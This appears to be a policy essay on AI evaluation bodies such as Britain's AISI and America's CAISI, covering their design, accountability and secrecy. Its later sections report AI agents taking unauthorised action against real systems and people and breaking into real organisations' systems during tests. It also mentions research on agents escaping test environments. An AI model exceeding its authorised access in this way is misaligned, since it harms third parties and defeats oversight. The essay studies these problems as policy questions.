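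A credible threat of expiry is also dangerous, because a body can expire even when almost everyone wants to keep it. In July 2023 the US government lost its authority to inspect high-risk chemical plants for protection against terrorism. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme, but one senator's objection blocked quick passage in the Senate. An AI developer that wanted to be rid of its evaluator might likewise need the help of only one well-placed legislator.

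Three other tools carry less risk of this:

- **A scheduled review** requires outsiders to examine the body every few years and the government to answer them. If nobody acts on the review, the body carries on.
- **A renewable mandate** puts the expiry date on a task. Ministers might direct an evaluator to test models' powers of persuasion for two years, after which the work stops unless they renew it.
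- **A permanent shell with temporary teams** keeps the computers, security clearances and access agreements in one lasting organisation. A team of eight could spend 18 months studying how agents escape from test environments and then disband, leaving its tools to the next team.

An evaluator could use all three, since they work on different things. A sunset clause would be better attached to a coercive power, such as an emergency power to delay a release, than to the evaluator itself. If that power lapsed by accident, the government could restore it without rehiring the evaluator's researchers.

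### From the Vaccine Taskforce to AISI

Britain modelled its AI evaluation body on the Vaccine Taskforce, a temporary body with an unusually clear goal. The government set up the Taskforce in spring 2020 to find and buy Covid-19 vaccines. Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist, agreed to chair it for about six months, reporting to the Prime Minister. The team mixed officials with people from the drug industry and backed several vaccines before anyone knew which would work. In December 2020 Britain began giving people the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, before any other Western country.

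Ministers announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 and said it was modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce. They gave it an initial £100 million and appointed an outside chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, who reported to the Prime Minister. They renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and it became the AI Safety Institute in November.

The conversion made sense because each new AI model needs testing, whereas the Vaccine Taskforce could stop buying once Britain had enough doses. Even that taskforce may have closed too soon. Ministers split its work between two other bodies in 2022, and Bingham has criticised the government for letting much of it lapse.

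The 2023 taskforce recruited well despite its short life, and AISI, the institute it became, kept recruiting. This is weak evidence that good people join only temporary bodies. AISI was new, had ministers' attention and offered competitive pay, any of which might explain its success.

Ministers later changed AISI with little effort, giving it a new name and narrower priorities in February 2025 and moving it to the Cabinet Office in July 2026. But Hogarth remained chair and the testing continued. The British arrangement has been flexible and, so far, fairly stable, though its stability has depended on ministers continuing to value the institute.

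### Three names for the American centre

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The announcement followed an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the next month.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the institute's earlier mission to "censorship" (Wallsten, 2026, *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*). But its staff kept testing models, and that year they helped find security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent.

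The centre's leadership was less stable than its work. In April 2026 the government hired a new director and dismissed him within days, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026) reported that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST then also served as acting director. In the autumn the centre received its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

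Control was meanwhile moving towards the White House. Reuters, citing an October article in The Information, reported that around the time of the April dismissal Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre. They were Michael Kratsios, who runs the science and technology policy office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The three senior officials due to move to the White House would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. It was Cairncross's office that reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from AISI.

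The Associated Press notes an argument that the transfer could help the centre, because being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. But the transfer also makes it easier for political officials to influence the centre's findings, and because the centre had already stopped publishing its reports, outsiders had little way to check whether officials had done so.

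### An endowed institution outside government

Scott Wallsten, president of the Technology Policy Institute, an American think tank, concludes that at least some of this work should be done outside government. In March 2026 he proposed a research institution with an irrevocable endowment of $250 million, mostly from AI companies. It would spend about $12 million a year on fourteen resident scholars and their visitors. Donors would have no board seats and no veto. The institution would be located away from Washington and Brussels so that its scholars would not spend their time networking with the people they studied.

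Scholars at Wallsten's proposed body would model competition between AI developers, study whether companies' safety policies change their behaviour, and investigate failures of governance, but they would not test AI models. Wallsten compares the body to the RAND Corporation, whose researchers worked out ideas such as nuclear deterrence without building bombs. Because the scholars would need no access to proprietary models, a developer could not punish them by withdrawing it.

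The case rests partly on what happened to the two government institutes. Wallsten says that the American one "was dismantled and repurposed within eighteen months" and that the British one suffered similarly. Their names and priorities did change, but he exaggerates the damage to their testing, especially in Britain. His university example is stronger. The Future of Humanity Institute had generous outside donors, but Oxford, its host, could still close it, and did so in 2024 because the institute fitted badly with how the university was run.

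Wallsten lists several reasons why he might be wrong:

- Heavy regulation of AI could entrench the biggest companies, which can best afford to comply.
- Some controls may be impossible. Governing AI through computing power could mean governing computing as a whole, and at least $1 billion of restricted chips reportedly reached China despite American export controls.
- Existing designs, such as those for aviation safety and arms control, may be good enough with some adaptation.
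- Several overlapping bodies might do better than one.
- AI may have no single problem for an institution to solve. Order on the internet emerged from technical standards, competition and piecemeal laws, though serious failures emerged as well.

The doubts about heavy regulation and impossible controls are mainly objections to governing AI, and his scholars could investigate both. The suggestion that existing designs are good enough is harder for him to answer, since he concedes that early testing by national institutes is already producing results. He replies that $12 million a year is cheap compared with discovering in ten years that nobody had done the thinking. That is probably true, but the same argument would justify almost any small institution.

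An endowment would suit an evaluator less well. At the same rate of spending, it would take about $1.7 billion to match AISI's budget. The evaluator would no longer depend on its donors for money, but it would still need their models, and a developer could refuse access even with no say over the budget.

Irrevocable funding also makes a useless institution hard to close. Wallsten suggests that if the research has not informed a single policy decision, regulatory design or corporate choice after five years, the trustees should revise or abandon the institution's design. He wants reviewers with no stake in the institution's survival to judge this. But the test is lenient, because almost any institution could point to one decision it had influenced. The Texas record also suggests that reviewers would recommend reform more often than closure.

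### What should be easy to change

The arguments for temporary and permanent bodies are mostly about different features of the same organisation, so a government can decide on each one separately. Methods, priorities and staff should be easy to change. Testers must be able to drop a test as soon as it stops being informative, and elected ministers have a legitimate say in which dangers matter most. Short contracts keep people moving between the evaluator and the laboratories, but they require rules on conflicts of interest.

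The rules on independence, access and the duty to publish should be hard to change. Ministers could choose an evaluator's topics but should have no power to alter a result. Access agreements should last several years and cover several models. The evaluator should have to publish its main findings by a deadline, with narrow exceptions for dangerous details.

This division would have allowed British ministers to drop bias from AISI's work in 2025, provided they announced it, which they did. It would not have prevented the move between departments in 2026. If Hogarth is right that random reorganisations drive staff away, ministers should have to explain such a move to Parliament before making it. Secure access would have been the hardest part to deliver, because the interruption that autumn came from Washington.

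The American history shows that a director should not be treated like ordinary staff. An evaluator may need new researchers every few years, but a government that can dismiss the director within days can put pressure on the whole staff. A fixed term would help, though perhaps not for long. A study of the federal labour relations board, cited by Lewis, found that presidents gained control of it through appointments in about two years on average, even though its members had fixed terms. The Supreme Court has also limited Congress's power to protect the heads of agencies from dismissal, although the head of a centre that only tests models might have a better claim to protection than the head of one that can punish companies.

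A duty to publish would probably have made more difference in 2026, because the centre's silence would then have broken the law and somebody could have challenged it. The planned transfer of three officials is a harder case, since staff should be able to move, and the important question is who can edit their findings after they arrive.

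## Who holds evaluation bodies to account

A minister or official who can edit an evaluator's findings should be accountable for the edits. The evaluator should also be accountable for its own work, because it might miss a dangerous ability, raise a false alarm, be lenient with a company its staff hope to join, or let a test damage a third party's computers.

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face formal consequences, such as dismissal, or informal ones, such as bad publicity. A body that publishes its reports online is transparent, but by this definition it is not accountable until a specific person or body can question it about them.

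### Who can question each kind of evaluator

| Design | Who can question it | What they can see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist without a veto, such as AISI | Ministers | Almost anything they ask for | Change its priorities, leaders or budget, or close it |
| | Parliament | Published work and witnesses' answers | Criticise, legislate or bring down the government |
| Regulator with legal powers, such as the AI Office | European Parliament | Published decisions and commissioners' answers | Dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote |
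| | EU courts | The evidence behind a challenged decision | Annul the decision, or cancel or change a fine |
| Private evaluator | The developer that hires it | The full report | Hire somebody else |
| | A public supervisor | Whatever the law entitles it to see | Revoke its licence |

The legislatures' strongest sanctions, such as bringing down a government, are far too severe to use over a badly designed cyber test, so in practice legislators rely on criticism.

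The people who see the most of an evaluation body's work also tend to have a stake in its findings. A minister may be seeking investment from the company whose model failed a test, and a developer that pays for a test would like to pass it. Legislators and the public have less reason to prefer favourable results, but they see much less of the body's work.

Accountability also conflicts with independence. A forum strong enough to punish an evaluator for a bad test can usually punish it for an unwelcome result as well. The forum should therefore be able to act on how the evaluator ran a test, but not on what the test found. A statute can easily set this limit, but enforcing it is hard because a minister who dislikes a result can nearly always find fault with the method.

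### The democratic objection

By the 1990s, appointed boards ran much of what British government did locally, from hospitals to training schemes. Chris Skelcher studied them in *The Appointed State* (1998). Voters who disliked a board's decision could not vote its members out and could often do little more than complain to a minister. In *Jurisdictional Integrity, Polycentrism, and the Design of Democratic Governance* (2005), he took up the Hooghe and Marks typology and argued that special-purpose bodies tend to have weaker ties to elected institutions than general-purpose governments do.

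Yannis Papadopoulos reached a similar conclusion about networks in which officials, experts and interest groups work out policy together. *Problems of Democratic Accountability in Network and Multilevel Governance* (2007) argues that outsiders can barely see these networks, that parliaments have little control over them, and that few of their members represent ordinary citizens. The members may still hold one another to account quite strictly, because they will need each other's cooperation again. Papadopoulos calls this peer accountability and does not regard it as a substitute for democratic accountability.

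AI evaluation fits his description well. Testers in government, at private evaluators and at AI developers read each other's work and hire each other's staff. If one of them publishes a sloppy result, the others will probably criticise it within days. But none of them has much reason to ask whether the money spent on evaluation would do more good if it went to hospitals' cyber defences.

Specialisation also spreads responsibility across what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called "many hands". Suppose someone uses a new model to make a dangerous pathogen. The public evaluator tested an earlier version, the developer has since changed the safeguards, a private verifier checked only procedures, and the minister heard that the evidence was uncertain. Each can truthfully say that someone else was better placed to stop it.

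Voters can do little to hold evaluation bodies to account. A British voter has one vote every few years, and it has to cover taxes, schools, defence and every other issue as well as AI. Keeping track of separate bodies for testing, standards, enforcement and investigation takes specialist knowledge, and most specialists work for those bodies or for AI companies.

Another worry is that special-purpose bodies leave nobody to weigh one task against another. An evaluator will always see reasons for a longer review, and a business ministry will see reasons for a shorter one. Inside one government, a cabinet can settle the argument and take the blame. The worry is therefore fairly weak for AISI, because ministers still set its budget and priorities. It is much stronger for an industry body with guaranteed fees or an institution with an endowment, since no elected politician could move its money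 to something more urgent.

### Why a narrow task may be easier to judge

Defenders of specialised bodies reply that a vote for a general government carries too little information. A voter who likes a council's schools and hates its water policy cannot express both views with one vote, but can tell a water board exactly what is wrong.

In *Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (2003), Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate compared American states where voters elect the officials who regulate electricity companies with states where the governor or legislature appoints them. Residential electricity prices tended to be lower where voters chose the regulators. Besley and Coate's explanation is that few people choose a governor because of electricity prices, while the companies care about little else and can press the governor to appoint someone friendly. A separate election lets voters decide on that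 issue alone. Lower prices don't necessarily mean better regulation, though, because they can also discourage companies from maintaining the grid.

An AI evaluator has few duties, so a committee can ask whether it tested the models it promised to test, warned the right people in time, and published what it said it would. But the most important failure, missing a dangerous ability, may produce no evidence for years. A committee that cannot see missed dangers will be tempted to count completed tests instead, and an evaluator that knows this will run many quick tests.

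### What American special districts suggest

The best evidence on special-purpose government comes from American local districts, whose finances Christopher Berry studied in *Piling On* (2008) and the book *Imperfect Union* (2009). When park, library and fire districts cover the same homes, they all tax the same people. Each district gets full credit for its services but only part of the blame for the total tax bill, so each has a reason to tax a little more. Berry found that local government was larger in counties with more overlap, and estimated that the overlap accounted for roughly 10 cents of every dollar of local revenue.

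He also links the higher spending to who votes. Special district elections often attract fewer than one voter in ten, and those who vote include the district's employees, its contractors and the keenest users of its services. This makes the democratic objection harder to dismiss, because voters had the right to remove these boards and mostly did not use it. The spending figures are less conclusive, since places where people want more services may also create more districts.

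Megan Mullin's work on drinking water is more favourable to specialised bodies. In *The Conditional Effect of Specialized Governance on Public Policy* (2008) and *Governing the Tap* (2009), she compared the policies of specialised water districts with those of cities and counties that run their own supply. Specialisation helped most when water problems were mild, because water boards still focused on water while city councils turned to other things. When a shortage became severe, voters noticed and councils acted as well, so the difference shrank.

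If AI is similar, a specialised tester is most useful before the public is worried. The reaction to the Hugging Face intrusion is at least consistent with this. Within a few months, attorneys general, senators and a prime minister were paying attention, and none of them needed an evaluation body to tell them there was a problem.

These districts are still an imperfect guide to AI evaluators. Voters elect many of their boards, while governments appoint AI testers, so the turnout figures are not direct evidence about evaluators. Most evaluators also cannot tax anyone. Householders notice a dry tap or a large bill, but members of the public do not experience the quality of an AI test, and a model tested in London might cause harm in Jakarta.

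Two of Berry's points apply to AI evaluation in a different form. Low turnout mattered because it left decisions to the people with most at stake, and in AI those are the developers, who will answer every consultation and attend every meeting. Evaluators also share a common pool, the time of a developer's engineers in the weeks before a launch. AISI, the American centre, the AI Office and several private evaluators may all want some of it. Each gains from an extra week of the engineers' help but bears little of the harm from the total delay.

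### AISI's letter of 29 November

On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent the Prime Minister a four-page letter (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The next day, Burnham read two passages from it to the Liaison Committee, a cross-party group of the MPs who chair specialist committees (LBC, *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*), and promised to release the rest. The government published the full letter that afternoon.

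According to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the directors wrote that they were highly uncertain but believed "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be enough for much more capable systems.

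Publishing the full letter let people separate AISI's views from the Prime Minister's. The Reuters report attributes to AISI the view that AI which improves itself without human help "has come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript that Byrne published, Burnham says this himself, commenting on the passage he has just read. Readers can check the letter to see whether AISI made the same claim, instead of relying on a politician's account of what his experts thought.

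The hearing met most of Bovens's criteria. Burnham, the head of the government, gave an account and MPs questioned him. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business and science committee, pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence, and asked whether the companies would accept the government's principles. Burnham replied that his statement was partly based on conversations with them, including Anthropic. The hearing fell short on consequences, because the committee could embarrass Burnham but not overrule him.

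It was also an easy test, because the warning supported the agreement that Burnham wanted from the G20. He asked AISI to publish it, but no law required him to, and a letter criticising his own policy might have stayed unpublished. He was less forthcoming in September, when Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked in the Commons about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. The reply quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* was about AI's risks and benefits in general. It was de Zoete who told a committee that month that AISI did not have the model.

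Parliament can also question AISI directly. The institute gave evidence on 13 October, after former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and then representatives of four developers, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). But under civil service guidance, officials who appear before committees speak on behalf of their ministers, so AISI's staff are unlikely to criticise government policy in public.

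It is also unclear which committee is responsible for scrutinising AISI. AISI belongs to the Cabinet Office, while Byrne's committee shadows the business department. In September the science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, wrote to the AI minister about the Hugging Face incident. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she also asked how Matt Clifford could keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research, while taking a lobbying role at Anthropic. The overlap usefully produced more questions, but a committee with clear responsibility would be more likely to check the answers a year later.

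In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, Byrne's committee proposed a clearer division of responsibility. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept and answer to Parliament for it, and AISI would supply the technical evidence. A separate regulator would enforce the limits, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee also wants firms, the public and Parliament to know who sets the limits, on what evidence, and how to challenge them. This would add another body but reduce the problem of many hands, because each institution would answer for one identifiable decision.

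### The American centre goes quiet

In June 2026 administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented a new executive order, according to unnamed people cited in a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued testing internally. In August Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and in November, after several leadership changes, the centre was still not publishing its research, the Associated Press reported.

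The executive order set up a process for reviewing models with advanced cyber abilities. Several agencies build a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is dangerous enough to be covered. Hickok (2026) objects that the order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office (*Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*).

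The administration finalised a voluntary testing framework over the summer but had not published it by 10 September, as CBS News reported. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. It sued on 1 September, calling the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (Berg, *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

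Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that on 30 October the government withheld all 30 records, totalling 60 pages, including a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government cited exemptions for that document that protect classified material, information that other laws keep secret, and internal or privileged discussions.

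Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Foreign spies would learn from a public benchmark which attacks the United States can detect, and an assessment of a model's hacking skills could attract criminals to the model. There seems to be less reason to withhold the names of the participating organisations or the legal authority for the scheme, both of which Protect Democracy had requested. A White House spokesperson told TechRadar that even if materials were unclassified, officials were not "going to broadcast them to everyone" (*Federal agencies sued amid allegations*).

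CAISI was accountable throughout by Bovens's definition, because the White House could question it, judge it and silence it. Congress has stronger formal powers than a British committee, including subpoenas and control of the budget, but it did not have the reports, so the British MPs learned more.

Silence also makes it harder for the centre to defend itself. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their new models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. Outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI found little or its findings were too sensitive for the companies to mention.

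AISI's letter gave general advice, while CAISI's unpublished reports covered particular models. In both countries, though, political leaders decided what the public would see, and nothing required them to decide as they did.

### When the test itself does the damage

In AISI's test runs of July 2026, AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems and people. Models also broke into real organisations' systems during tests by Irregular, a private company that examines AI models' hacking abilities. These tests put outsiders at risk without their consent.

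When an AI agent breaks into a computer system during a test, it can be hard to say who is at fault. The developer trained the model and may have removed its safeguards at the tester's request. The tester wrote the task and built the environment that was supposed to contain the model. Another company may have supplied the network. Hacking laws mostly punish people who knowingly break in, so they fit badly when a tester's agent does so without being instructed to.

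AISI answers to ministers, who answer to Parliament. People harmed by its work can also go to court, because British law has let people sue the Crown for its employees' negligence since 1947. They would have to show that AISI owed them a duty of care and did not take reasonable precautions, and AISI would hold most of the evidence. AISI has published an account of its incidents, which claimants could use to start building a case.

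United States federal law allows people to sue the government for negligence, but not over choices based on policy, and generally not over the actions of independent contractors. If an agency hires a private firm to run a risky test, anyone the test harms may therefore be able to sue only the firm.

Irregular and firms like it answer mainly to their clients. An injured organisation can sue if it finds out who was responsible, but no minister has to explain what happened and no licensing authority can suspend the firm. The client may prefer to keep the incident quiet, since it embarrasses the developer too. A licence for testers who run dangerous models should therefore require them to tell the victims and an outside investigator within a day or two. The same duty should apply to AISI, which otherwise reports on itself.

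Heavy liability could make testing worse. A firm that fears lawsuits will choose tests in which little can go wrong, and those are the least likely to show what a model would do in the real world. One remedy is to compensate victims from a fund regardless of fault, and to punish the tester separately if its containment was careless. The United States has compensated people injured by certain vaccines in roughly this way since 1988, using a tax on each dose. Developers could finance a similar fund for AI tests.

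### Five remedies

Any remedy has to avoid leaking dangerous information, and it has to work before the next model makes the finding obsolete.

Tiered publication does well on both counts. Within days of a model's release, the evaluator would publish a summary of a page or two stating which version it tested, for how long, with what access, what it broadly found and what it could not check. The developer and the regulator would get the details, and any working method of attack would stay classified. Most of the information in the summary already exists when a test ends, so publishing it adds little delay.

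The weak point is who decides what goes in which tier. Officials rarely get in trouble for keeping too much secret, and companies will claim that embarrassing facts are commercially sensitive. Each withheld item should therefore have a stated reason and an expiry date. There is a precedent in computer security, where Google's Project Zero team normally gives a company 90 days to fix a software flaw before publishing the details.

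Legislators with access to secrets could review material that evaluation bodies can't make public. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee does this for the spy agencies, and the intelligence committees of Congress have a similar role. This arrangement protects secrets well, but it is slow. The British committee's report on Russian interference reached the Prime Minister in October 2019 but wasn't published until July 2020, after an election and a long wait for new members. Developers can release and replace two or three generations of models in that time. The Prime Minister also nominates the committee's members and can have material removed from its reports.

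A private briefing to legislators can still be quick, and if they learn that a serious finding is missing, they can put pressure on ministers without revealing what it was. They would need technical staff, though, because a politician reading a 200-page test report without help may not notice that the testers made only three attempts.

An outside audit of the evaluator would check whether tests ran as described, whether anyone altered the conclusions afterwards, and whether warnings reached the right people. The Government Accountability Office could do this in the United States and the National Audit Office in Britain, with help from a few specialists with security clearances, borrowed from universities or foreign evaluators. The audit would not cause delays because it would take place after the evaluation.

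Random checks would work here much as they would on private evaluators. If officials had softened three of a year's 30 reports, an auditor who picked ten files at random would have a 72 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Testers could help deter such changes at little expense by lodging a sealed copy of their conclusions with the auditor on the day a test ends, so that anyone who later edits the report knows the original exists. These audits would be less likely to catch a test that was run honestly but designed badly, so the auditors should sometimes pay another evaluator to repeat a test.

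**Court review** suits questions of law, such as whether an agency had the power to act as it did or may keep a document secret. In the American lawsuit, a judge can read the withheld pages in private and order their release. Courts have generally not let agencies withhold a policy they have adopted and apply by calling it internal discussion. This may help Protect Democracy get the framework, though the classified parts will be harder to get.

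But courts are slow. Protect Democracy waited 84 days for its request to be refused, nearly three times as long as the 30-day review Hassabis proposed for a model. Judges also hear from whoever can afford to sue. A developer will challenge a finding that its model is dangerous, but few people would have the money, evidence or legal standing to challenge a finding that it is safe. If courts were the only check, evaluators would become wary of offending developers.

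**Public seats on boards** are the most direct answer to Papadopoulos's complaint that few people in these networks represent citizens. FINRA's rules already require public governors to outnumber the industry's. Public members should not vote on individual tests, because that would slow the tests down and require every public member to have a security clearance. They could meet a few times a year to decide what the evaluator should test for and to examine its staff's conflicts of interest. Such members could have demanded an explanation when British ministers dropped bias from AISI's work in 2025.

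How well outside members can hold an evaluation body to account depends heavily on who appoints them. Ministers could choose people who will not cause trouble, which was one of the complaints about Britain's appointed boards. Elections would probably attract as few voters as they do in the special districts Berry studied. A legislature could fill the seats instead, with some reserved for the opposition's nominees. Even then, two or three outsiders among specialists will rely heavily on the staff for information, so they should have a small budget to commission advice from someone else.
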